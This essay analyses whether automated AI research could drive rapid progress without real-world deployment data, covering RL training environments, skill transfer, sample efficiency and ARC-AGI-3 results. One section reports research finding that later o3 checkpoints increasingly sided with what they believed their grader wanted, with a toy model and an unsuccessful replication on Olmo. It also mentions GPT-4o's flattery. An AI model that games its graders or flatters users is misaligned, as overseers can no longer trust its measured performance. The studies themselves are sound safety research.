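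A laboratory might make progress with mediocre research taste. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If AI does that work, each human researcher can direct far more research. This is a good reason to expect acceleration before full automation, but a weaker reason to think taste will stop mattering, because experiments that take almost no human time still use scarce computing power. Anthropic says its staff already have far more ideas than they can pursue. Choosing well matters more when there are more ideas to test on the same computers.

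Trying many ideas on small models can partly substitute for choosing ideas well, but small experiments can mislead. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed their own experiments and closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing power. Their method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. Reed's worry about Goodhart's law therefore applies to AI research too, but there a laboratory can discover the problem itself by running a larger experiment.

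OpenAI's results for monitoring and troubleshooting are evidence that agents can learn much of another skill on Reed's list, running a cluster. Coordination, also on the list, is harder to assess. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that OpenAI's agents produced, but a decision to cancel a project takes far fewer words than a program. Reed also mentions making chips, where most of the know-how belongs to other companies. He doubts that even cameras on every employee of TSMC, the chip manufacturer, would produce usable training data without months of recording and several failed attempts. That would slow an expansion of hardware, but a software intelligence explosion by definition uses roughly the existing hardware.

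### The paradigm tax

Forethought describes a further difficulty it calls the paradigm tax. When AI first matches human researchers overall, it will probably still need many more examples than a person to learn something new. It will understand the Transformer well because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. If the AI then invents a replacement, no such material will exist, and the AI may be worse than a human researcher at using its own invention. New programming languages and new ways of organising research would cause the same problem, and would make RL environments based on the old ways less useful.

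The AI could write a paper about its discovery, and developers could add it to the next model's training data. Forethought replies that today's models did not learn about the Transformer from the original paper, and that they learn poorly from a handful of documents. The AI would therefore have to produce a large and varied collection of examples, which takes computing power, and models often learn less from AI-written text than from human writing. The AI would also have to understand the discovery well enough to write good examples, but Forethought observes that physicists understand general relativity far better today than Einstein did in 1917.

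Internal use would supply some of the missing material. Agents that use a new method leave behind code, failed runs and measurements. The AI writes the code, but running it shows whether it works, so these records contain more than the AI's opinion of its own idea. As a modest precedent, agents already work successfully on the laboratories' private code, which presumably appears in no public text. But most private methods are probably variations on public ones, so a new paradigm would be a harder test. Researchers could approximate that test by training a model only on text from before 2017, when the Transformer appeared, and measuring how many experiment logs it needs to use a Transformer well.

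Forethought gives two reasons why the tax would slow progress without stopping it from accelerating. First, every new paradigm starts without a body of writing about it, so the tax makes each step harder by about the same amount, and steps that were getting shorter would keep getting shorter. Second, a company might face the tax only once, because the problem disappears when its training methods can teach a model a new idea from little material.

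The first reason depends on the tax staying about the same size, which is not obvious. The first successor to the Transformer may share most of its mathematics and code with things people have written about, but the fifth may share very little. The tax could then rise early in the explosion, before better learning methods remove it. If it rose fast enough, progress might stop accelerating for a time. Companies might also avoid promising methods because switching to them costs too much, which Forethought acknowledges would narrow the search and slow progress too.

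Reed has a different doubt about new paradigms. He told Transformer that even a very good automated researcher would probably be worse at inventing them. Anthropic does not rule this out, and one of its three scenarios for the future is a stall that only a new idea could end. If Reed is right, Forethought's case is much weaker, because it relies on automated researchers finding a much more efficient learning algorithm. But it is hard to see how customers would help, since a hospital or bank that uses a model has no tutorials on an architecture that nobody has invented and knows no better than the laboratory which experiment to run next.

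### What the laboratory's own work leaves out

An AI laboratory's staff are unusual users because they know how models fail, describe technical problems precisely, and can often tell when an answer is wrong. A model that works well for them may still misunderstand a customer who leaves out important facts or does not know what to ask for. OpenAI, for example, did not recognise how serious the flattery in its GPT-4o update was until after it had released the update to the public.

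The work that produces this feedback is also unusual. OpenAI reports that its researchers' use of agents is growing faster than that of its other teams, so the feedback is becoming more concentrated on research. Forethought expects training to be just as concentrated during an intelligence explosion, with companies training their models on AI research, related fields such as mathematics and computer security, and general skills such as using a computer and staying on course through long tasks. Companies would have little reason to cover the details of most other jobs. A laboratory's lawyers and accountants could provide some examples of their work, but the laboratory doesn't treat patients or grow crops, and its physical work is mostly confined to its buildings and data centres.

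Anthropic expects the skills of an automated AI researcher to transfer to the rest of science. Its figures on internal use don't test this, because nearly all of them concern software and AI experiments.

For AI research itself, real use is needed only in the weakest sense, which is that a laboratory without users would probably improve more slowly. Outside programmers give a developer a wider range of coding problems than its own staff would, and customers' payments buy the computers. But the gaps that Reed and Forethought identify are in experience of doing AI research, and a laboratory fills them by doing more of it, as fast as its experiments and computing power allow.

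## Whether a skill has to be practised to be learned

A laboratory can give its models plenty of practice at AI research, but it has no patients, tenants or juries for them to practise on. How much this matters depends on whether Reed's first two premises are true: that models get good only at what they practise, and that AI companies lack the material for practising most kinds of work.

### Uneven ability

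AI researchers use "jaggedness" to mean that a model can be excellent at one task and poor at another that people find no harder. Human abilities tend to go together. Anyone who can pass the bar exam can quickly learn noughts and crosses, so an employer can infer a lot about a person's other abilities from an exam result. That inference often fails for a model. Reed thinks jaggedness mostly reflects what is in the training data, and he sees no reason for it to end when AI takes over AI research.

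Reed thinks code records the work itself, while most text about other jobs only describes them. His example is Dominion, a card game with plenty of strategy advice online. Claude can write persuasively about the game but isn't great at playing it. He attributes this to training that favoured good-looking advice over winning moves, and compares it to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess.

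The contrast is less sharp than he makes it. Plenty of other professional work also produces documents, such as contracts and court judgments, and many of these are public. Published code leaves out most of the steps that produced it. But unlike a contract, code can be tested quickly to see whether it works. A published proof in mathematics also leaves out the failed attempts, but a program can often check an answer. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the AI industry, notes that when OpenAI used reinforcement learning to turn GPT-4o into its first reasoning model, o1, the gains were largest in fields with checkable answers. If checking matters more than records, a company can make up for missing records by building tasks with good graders. AI companies now spend heavily on building such tasks.

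### The trade in practice tasks

An RL environment for office work is often a copy of a piece of software with a set of tasks. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for the research organisation Epoch AI, describe copies of Excel, Airbnb and the Bloomberg terminal used in finance. In the Excel copy, a task might be to turn raw data into a table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the model's table with a reference solution. One such environment can support hundreds of tasks.

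Making a good task takes a lot of work. At Mechanize, a company of around 35 people that makes programming tasks for the leading AI laboratories, one engineer handles each task from idea to delivery and typically spends a week on it. The engineer looks for something current models cannot do, writes the instructions, and builds a grader that combines automatic tests with a marking scheme for another AI to apply. Quality checks take the most time, because the engineer has to find out why models fail. A model may have ignored the conventions of the existing code, which is a real weakness, or the grader may have required a name that the model had no way of knowing, which is a fault in the task.

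A model also has to be slightly good at a task before it can usefully practise it. Reinforcement learning works by comparing better and worse attempts at the same task, so a model learns nothing if every attempt fails. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees want a success rate of at least 2 or 3% before training begins. At 2%, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%. At a success rate of one in 10,000, the chance is about 0.6%.

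According to the same interviews, most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, a copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000. Mechanize's tasks are probably at the expensive end. It advertises salaries of $300,000 to $400,000 for the engineers who build them, so a week of one engineer's work costs roughly $6,000 to $8,000 before any other expense. A seller can recover some of the cost by supplying the same task to several laboratories.

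In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, written for Mechanize, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argued that laboratories should be willing to pay thousands of dollars per task. They assumed that each time a developer trains on a task, the model makes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each. At $15 per million tokens, that costs $480 in computing power. Using the task five times costs $2,400, and spending that much on a badly made $100 task makes little sense. The article is partly a sales pitch, but Barber and Denain heard a similar complaint from a researcher at a laboratory, who said that many of the copied websites are too buggy to be useful.

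Outside programming, the sellers recruit professionals. Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* describes a legal environment built with lawyers from firms such as Latham & Watkins. The lawyers write up a scenario from real projects they have worked on and outline the emails, messages and files that would go with it, and AI helps fill these in. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters are offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour for work with no client involved.

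Mercor, one of the best-known suppliers of such experts, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a summary of a report by The Information. About 91% of that came from AI model developers, and Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. In July it moved into simulated workplaces by buying Deeptune, a company that specialises in them, according to *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026).

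Developers buy records of real work too. In China, a single record of how someone used an app can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a complete record of someone carrying out a piece of work for about 10,000 yuan, according to 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). In the same article, the founder of a profitable AI app asks a friend at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, where the technology is heading, and the friend advises him to sell his users' data. These prices support Reed's view that such data is scarce and valuable. These sales also show that an AI company can get the data from someone else's product without waiting for its own to spread. But buyers now test whether a purchase improves the model, and they have blacklisted some suppliers whose data was a mess.

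AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, according to Transformer. The six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes estimate in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). Computing power costs far more. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

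Money is unlikely to be the main limit. A thousand tasks for each of a thousand occupations, at $2,000 a task, would cost $2 billion, which is less than Anthropic spends on computing in three weeks. But nobody knows whether a thousand tasks would teach a model an occupation. Good supervision is also harder to buy than the tasks. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is hard.

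### What the spending implies

Patel draws the pessimistic conclusion from this trade that AI companies must expect their models to remain poor at transferring skills. People do not practise using every program they might need before starting a job. He argues that if the companies expected to have a model soon that could learn at work as people do, they would have little reason to teach it Excel in advance, as they are now paying to do.

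He quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compares the present effort to the expert systems of the 1980s. Programmers wrote specialists' knowledge into those systems as explicit rules. Companies now pay specialists for worked examples and train models to imitate those examples. Millidge thinks the need for so much expert effort shows that models still lack the core learning ability of a general intelligence, so he came to expect such an AI slightly later. The comparison is imperfect, because a list of rules covers only the cases its writers thought of, while a model can sometimes apply what it learned from examples to a new case.

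Patel himself considers the reply that teaching a skill once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately. He accepts this for common tools such as web browsers but thinks that most jobs depend on knowledge specific to a company. He gives the example of a biologist who had to judge whether dots on her slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel answers that a human assistant would not need one training project for this laboratory's slides and another for the next small task. This is a good account of what current models lack, but it doesn't justify the inference from spending, since a company with a much better learner would still save money by teaching Excel to every copy in advance.

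Another explanation is commercial. A founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories concentrate on skills that are valuable and measurable, and office work is both. An AI company needs customers this year, whatever it expects to invent in three years. This need also explains why a company trying to automate its own research would teach a model to make PowerPoint slides, which Patel finds telling.

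Practice tasks are also useful only for a short time, since a developer may discard one once a model passes it about 70% of the time. A purchase that pays for itself within a year is weak evidence of what the company expects after that. The sums are modest by the companies' standards, too. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. Anthropic's computing bill is now close to $40 billion a year, so it could easily spend that much on a stopgap.

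The spending is therefore weak evidence about future breakthroughs, but it does suggest that companies see limited transfer in their current models. Reed adds that the companies have had plenty of time to demonstrate more. Patel repeatedly asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, why reinforcement learning should generalise. By Reed's account, the answers all amounted to a comparison with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that became more versatile through pretraining on a wide range of internet text. Reed finds the comparison weak, but it does imply a testable prediction, that transfer should improve as the practice becomes more varied.

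### How far practice carries over

Reinforcement learning might teach a model something new or only make it use what it already knows. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines this using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which people can interpret. The study kept the autoencoder fixed to follow the same features throughout training. The changes were small, gradual and concentrated in features near the model's output that govern formatting. Adjusting those features directly recovered around 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning.

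*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tests this by varying how likely a model is to produce the right behaviour before training starts. One of its tasks is a competition problem about counting pairs of whole numbers that satisfy an equation. The model's initial ability determined whether training succeeded. This would be expected with 64 attempts, because a model that very rarely produces the right behaviour will probably not produce it in that many tries.

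Other results suggest the opposite. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, describes the question as a central debate and cites experiments in which even random rewards improved a model's mathematics, apparently by activating useful habits such as reasoning in code. But it also cites work in which much longer training, with periodic resets, led models to strategies that were absent beforehand. Epoch AI likewise argues that more reinforcement learning can enable a model to do tasks that it previously could not do, however long it spent thinking. How much training such gains require is disputed. Patel cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that a gain comparable to a new GPT generation would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning. Epoch AI replies that there is little data and that the methods have probably become much more efficient.

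These findings complicate Reed's first premise. If a short period of practice only brings out a skill, the model must have learned most of it by reading. But such practice would help little in occupations that the training text barely covers, because the model would have learned little for it to bring out.

A more direct test is to train a model in some fields and examine it in others. OpenAI did this with traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, and found broad improvements on other tests of behaviour. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters. They ran 100 training steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts, or about 51,000 attempts. The model's behaviour improved in fields left out of training and on other alignment tests. The effect was much weaker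 in two other models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. They suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

Truthfulness probably transfers more easily than professional skill. Someone who is honest about medicine can be honest about tax without knowing much about it, but has to know tax to prepare a return. The best examples of skill transfer involve new combinations of abilities a model already has. SemiAnalysis notes that OpenAI's o3 could work out where a photograph was taken, although nobody had explicitly trained it to. It could already zoom in on pictures, reason about what it saw and run calculations.

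Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, makes a similar argument about doing someone's taxes. The whole job might take hours, but nearly all of it consists of common, short steps, such as navigating a menu, that a model could practise separately and a developer can check one at a time. This probably works well for routine jobs and less well for jobs like negotiation, where a concession that looks sensible on its own may be a mistake given what happens later. A founder whom Barber and Denain interviewed also said that practice on mathematics tasks, which are easy to make, transfers less than practice on other tasks.

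Recent theory helps to explain which things spread. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, closely tracks changes in small language models during reinforcement learning. In its simplest form it is

change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with relative success.

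Suppose half of a model's attempts at a task include a check of the answer, and these score 0.6 on average while the rest score 0.4. If training made each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its score, the share with a check would rise from 50% to 60% after one round, even though nobody had rewarded checking itself. The habit of checking could help with many other tasks. Training would reinforce knowledge of one company's filing system just as easily, but that knowledge would be useless elsewhere.

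Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, uses a related framework to predict that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. If a developer spreads 1,000 attempts over 100 environments, a trick that works in only one of them can earn a reward in about ten attempts, while a general strategy can earn one in all 1,000. The prediction supports Amodei's expectation that variety brings transfer.

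But the general strategy might be reward-seeking, in which a model works out what the grader wants and supplies it, rather than skill at the work. *Physics of RL* finds in a toy mathematical model that even a very rare tendency towards reward-seeking can come to dominate if the training is varied enough. In an experiment with versions of o3 from different stages of one training run, Apollo Research and OpenAI found that later versions sided more with what they believed their grader wanted. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce this on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no effect. A model that is good at working out what people want could adapt to a new job quickly, but it could also do badly wherever what people measure differs from what they need.

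### Exams and jobs

Scores on broad exams have risen very fast. When Phan and colleagues introduced Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning in many disciplines, in January 2025, the best score was 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools. Companies have spent billions of dollars on doctors, PhDs and other experts who write questions and worked answers aimed at the abilities that benchmarks measure. Millidge's observation suggests that high scores across many subjects could partly come from material bought separately for each subject, rather than from a general gain in ability.

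GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, is closer to real jobs. Scores such as those in Cursor's September comparison rank models but do not show how much of a job any of them could take over. SemiAnalysis considers GDPval the best example of a shift towards testing usefulness, but says it leans towards unusually specific digital work. At many workplaces, somebody first has to turn a vague problem into a specific assignment.

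Results on actual jobs are lower than on exams, even in the field where models get the most practice. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers no, based on early evidence from a new test called InnovationEval. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents still finished fewer than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. That share had doubled since March, though, so the gap between exams and jobs is closing. It is much less clear whether the gap is closing as fast in occupations with fewer practice tasks.

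Reed's first premise is roughly right for models trained by current methods. Practice improves a model's performance on the tasks it practises and on new combinations of their parts, and it improves some general habits. But there is little sign that it gives a model the specialised skills of an occupation it has barely encountered. All this evidence comes from current learning algorithms, though, and a better one might need far less practice.

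In robotics, the amount of practice needed can depend heavily on the learner. Patel points out that people need very little training to do useful work with today's robots by remote control, while companies collect data from a thousand homes to teach a model to pick up dishes or fold laundry. The robot is the same in both cases. Human operators still have to practise, but they also bring a lifetime of handling objects, so some of their advantage comes from earlier experience and some from learning faster. Automated researchers would need to find out how much of that advantage they could reproduce in software.

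## Learning more from less real data

Today's models need a lot of practice to do a job well. If an AI could learn a job from as little experience as a person needs, the shortage of practice material that Reed describes would matter much less. The main reply to his argument is that automated researchers could invent such an AI inside the data centre.

The reply depends on the difference between a trained model and the learning algorithm that produced it. A network trained on chess is a fixed set of numbers that is useless for Go. The learning algorithm found those numbers by playing games and adjusting the numbers based on who won, and it can find different numbers that play Go in the same way. The evidence for jaggedness comes mostly from trained models, so it is a weak guide to how widely a learning algorithm could be used.

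Forethought's argument works only if the algorithm succeeds in fields other than those it was developed in, and needs little data from them. The usual precedents are better evidence that an algorithm can succeed in new fields than that it can do so with little data.

### Three precedents

AlphaZero is the simplest case, but chess and Go share three features that a salary negotiation lacks: the rules never change, both players see the whole board, and a program can tell who won. AlphaZero also played an enormous number of games against itself, so it shows that the same learner can learn different board games, but not that it can learn from little experience.

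The Transformer moved much further, from text to images, audio and robot control. This is good evidence that a learning method can work far outside the field it was designed for. In each new field, though, developers had to train a new network on a large collection of data, so this precedent also doesn't show how little data would be enough.

Human learning is the only one of the three that is both general and efficient, and its generality evolved without being a goal. Forethought adds that an AI company has a big advantage over evolution because it can aim for general learning, measure it and try again. Humans prove that a general, efficient learner is possible, but they are weaker evidence that anyone could develop one in a data centre. Our ancestors learned in a physical world among people who cooperated, competed and lied, and many modern jobs need the abilities this required. People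 also designed those jobs, and the textbooks for them, around what humans can learn.

### The teenager and the self-driving car

According to Transformer, the robotaxi company Waymo needed many orders of magnitude more driving to train its cars than the teenager's 20 or so hours of practice. Even three orders of magnitude, a factor of 1,000, would mean 20,000 hours, or more than two years of driving day and night.

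But the teenager has also spent about 16 years, or 90,000 waking hours, learning to judge distances, recognise objects and predict what other people will do. A learner driver who sees a ball roll into the road already knows that a child may follow it. The comparison therefore reflects both how much a learner gets out of each hour and how much it knew beforehand.

Either advantage would be enough for Forethought's argument, which depends on how much new data an AI needs for each new job. A language model also has a head start, because it has been trained on far more text than anyone could read. If Reed is right that most of this text only describes work, the head start may be smaller than it looks, and the model would have to learn better to make up the difference.

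### Four routes to a better learner

Forethought thinks AI will probably match or beat human sample efficiency by the end of a software intelligence explosion, and suggests four ways this could happen.

The first is better training from scratch. As a small example, Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes training a small Transformer on only about 1,000 coloured-grid puzzles, each with a different rule. The training used no internet text and took an hour and a half on one graphics card. The model solved 44% of the test puzzles, more than many large language models. However, every concept in the test puzzles also appeared in the training ones, and the same approach solved only 7% of the puzzles in the harder second version of the test. Forethought is unsure whether this route will reach human level, because it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of training language models has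 improved.

The second is learning within the context window, the material a model can take into account at one time. A model shown ten invoices that an accountant has corrected may handle the eleventh properly, even though the numbers set during its training have not changed. This already takes far fewer examples than training does. Forethought expects that going much further will require "neuralese", in which models keep their working notes as internal numerical states instead of words. Models could then build up new concepts on the job that are hard to put into a sentence.

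A third possibility is synthetic data. A developer with recordings of 50 insurance claims could have an AI write thousands of variations, then train the next model on the recordings and variations together. The model would still train on a huge number of examples, but only 50 would have to come from an insurer. This helps only if the variations are realistic.

Finally, if current deep learning turns out to have a hard limit on sample efficiency, companies could use huge numbers of automated researchers to search for a different approach. There is less evidence for this route than for the others, since nobody knows what the researchers would find.

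The overall prediction is more plausible than any single route because it needs only one of them, or some mixture, to work. But the routes could all fail together if researchers in a data centre could not tell which candidate would learn real jobs well.

Forethought's case depends on learning algorithms transferring better than trained models do. But a model's ability to learn in context also comes from training, so it may be as uneven as the model's other abilities. The model might pick up a new programming language in minutes and still be slow to learn what a particular client cares about.

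### How much of past progress was better learning

Forecasters often use the speed of past software progress to predict how fast automated researchers would improve AI. They usually measure that progress by how much less computing power a new method needs to reach the same score as an old one. If it needs a third as much, software has become three times as efficient. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

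Ho doubts that learning algorithms are improving as fast as this suggests. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Their designs do not look different enough to explain that. He thinks much of the gain came from better data, and much of the rest from a few design changes that help more as training runs get larger.

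In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that improvements in data account for most of what is counted as algorithmic progress. Alibaba's Qwen3 has practically the same design and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is more plentiful and much closer to what the benchmarks test. He says he is arguing from experience, and proposes testing the claim by training old and new designs on old and new data.

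*Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports an experiment that combined seven published recipes for building a model with seven public data sets, all from 2019 to 2025. At the largest size tested, the newest data cut the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were largely independent, since adding them explained 88% of the variation in scores.

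The 3.7 works out to 24% a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a similar figure for the core learning algorithm, about 30% a year since 2018, excluding the adoption of the Transformer. But the experiment used tiny models and fairly easy multiple-choice tests. It may understate the value of new designs that mainly helped by making much larger training runs possible, and overstate the value of careful filtering, which small models need more than big ones do.

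Reed cites Ho and Millidge to argue that the industry has no strong record of improving sample efficiency, and he seems to be right about the record. Even the 24% figure measures computing power, and a method can halve the computing a model needs without reducing how many hours of a surgeon's work someone has to record.

The same record supports his wider argument less well. Most of the data sets in the experiment were different selections from one crawl of the web, and researchers improved them without needing customers, by filtering pages and checking which selection trained the better model. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, observed that automated researchers could do much of this work too. But filtering web pages could not give a model a skill that is missing from the web.

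The design changes that help more at larger scales raise a different problem. Ho describes experiments that compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older text-processing network. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10¹⁵ calculations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the next great learning algorithm also shows its advantage mainly in large runs, automated researchers with a fixed stock of hardware may have trouble recognising it. Forethought considers the possibility that progress might be half as fast if the computing power for training stopped growing. This would halve *r*, which has to be above one for progress to accelerate, so an *r* of 1.6 would become 0.8. Forethought reasonably classes this as a shortage of computing power, but the shortage could still delay a better learning algorithm.

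### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a test that François Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, gives more direct evidence on learning from little experience. The model enters a simple turn-based game without any instructions and has to find out what the controls do, work out what counts as winning, and then win. The score depends on how many actions the model takes compared with people, so it measures how much experience the model needs.

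ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the human baseline comes from about 500 members of the public. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. This is a demanding standard because it excludes people who failed the level. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

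When the test came out, the best-scoring leading model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.50%, according to Buntz (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. By September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. In November GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% and 100%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

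The two setups differ in what information the model keeps. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. These two settings alone raised the score of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% by building a more elaborate agent system around it. Some of the models' earlier failures therefore came from poor memory, which engineers could fix without new real-world data.

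In another setup, GPT-6 Astra could run its own code, which let ARC Prize follow how it learned. In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program for finding its way around, then one with the rules of combat, then one that modelled the patrols. It used a fourth program to check its predictions against what happened.

On the adapted setup, without those coding tools, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient. 凤凰网's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra used 64.1% fewer actions on the 25 public games.

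These results make it hard to argue that AI cannot learn quickly in an unfamiliar setting. Astra's efficiency did require a lot of computing, which data centres have. The run that scored 99.9% cost almost $19,000, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted. If an AI can replace experience with computing on this scale, scarce real-world data becomes less of an obstacle.

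However, the games are much tidier than a job, with fixed rules and a definite way to win, and ARC Prize does not regard a perfect score as proof of general intelligence. Because 25 of the games are public, a developer could also have trained its model on thousands of similar ones. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) complains that outsiders know little about how the system works, and he expects it to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that a team called Tufa Labs won a separate ARC-AGI-3 contest with a score of 72.56%, using open-source software that runs offline. Evidently, a system built for these games can score well without being a general learner.

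GPT-6.2 Astra's performance already gives some support to Marcus's doubt. Every ARC-AGI-3 game requires the player to infer an unstated goal, which Astra does perfectly. Yet Mowshowitz finds that it has great difficulty working out what its users want, and 凤凰网 reports that a test on an early user's project ran for seven days without progress. We would expect this if the ability to learn in context is itself uneven across tasks.

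### When there is no data to learn from

Reed's objection that efficiency is useless without data applies to all four routes. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, getting AI to today's level at coding would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most other tasks have no comparable source of data. No AI company, for instance, has much data on which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most.

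This is a sound objection to the idea that an AI could be expert in everything before it leaves the data centre, but Forethought's AI would collect data on each job afterwards. Suppose that teaching an AI to code without data from the internet would have taken 20 billion hours of human effort. An AI that learned from one ten-thousandth as much would need 2 million hours, which a thousand people could supply in a year. A person needs far less, perhaps 10,000 hours, to become a good programmer.

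So even if Reed is right that superintelligence would have to wait for real data, the wait could be shorter than he claims. His drone example is a harder case because there is no expert to record who already knows the answer, so somebody has to build the drones and see what happens to them.

### Testing a learner on tasks it was not built for

Reed also doubts that automated researchers could develop a good learning algorithm without a varied set of real problems to try it on. If two algorithms did equally well on mathematics, the researchers could not tell which would be better at running a warehouse.

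Forethought proposes a test for this. Researchers would develop a learning algorithm on one group of digital tasks, such as coding and mathematics, then see how quickly it learns very different ones, such as the online game World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and badly designed government IT systems, along with a few physical tasks. If it learned these slowly, they would change the algorithm. Tom Davidson similarly told Transformer that an AI which could quickly learn to practise law, play Pokémon and predict drug discoveries would probably have found a general way of learning.

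The test is sensible, and a laboratory could begin it with today's models, but it could mislead in two ways. If researchers try a thousand algorithms on the same accounting software and keep the best, it may have won only because it happens to suit that software. This is Goodhart's law again, and the usual remedy is to hold back some tasks until the end. A harder problem is that digital tasks have a lot in common, however different they look. The computer records everything, the learner can start again after a mistake, and the result usually comes quickly. An algorithm could come to depend on these conditions without anyone noticing.

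Much of the evidence would therefore have to come from the few physical tasks. A laboratory could arrange these without customers. For example, it could hire a cook, a plumber and a nursery teacher to train the AI as they would train an apprentice, and count the hours it took. A few dozen varied apprenticeships would be much better evidence than another thousand computer games, but they would take weeks or months because the AI would have to wait for physical processes such as bread rising.

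### Whether a poor learner can invent a good one

Patel finds it very implausible that automated researchers without the basic learning abilities of a child could solve a problem that people have struggled with for most of a century. He compares the plan to the old joke about a business that loses money on every sale but will make it up in volume.

An inventor does not need to have the ability it is trying to create, though. Evolution could not learn as a child does, but it produced children by trial and error. That took an extremely long time, but automated researchers could draw on everything people have written about learning and measure their progress directly. They could give two algorithms the same hundred examples and see which scored higher afterwards. Learning from few examples is therefore one of the easier problems in AI research to score, at least on digital tasks.

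Patel also wrote this in December 2025, before models could learn ARC-AGI-3 games faster than most people. His premise now holds better for lasting learning than for learning within one session. Still, the long history of failure suggests that small improvements to existing methods may not be enough, and Reed expects automated researchers to be weakest at inventing new paradigms.

Patel expects companies to improve AI's ability to learn on the job step by step, as they did with in-context learning after GPT-3, rather than through a single breakthrough. He thinks reaching human level may take another 5 to 10 years. This timetable is compatible with Forethought's argument if automated researchers can shorten it. At ten times the normal pace, 5 to 10 years of progress would take 6 to 12 months. At twice the normal pace, roughly what METR estimated for Anthropic in October 2026, it would take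 2.5 to 5 years.

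## Simulation, synthetic data and self-play in place of real use

Even a very efficient learner needs something to practise on. Reed's fourth premise is that a laboratory cannot produce that practice for itself with simulations and synthetic data, but for some kinds of work it clearly can. A computer can generate its own feedback if it has the rules of the situation, as in chess, or if a result is much easier to check than to produce, as with a sudoku.

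### How a computer makes its own practice

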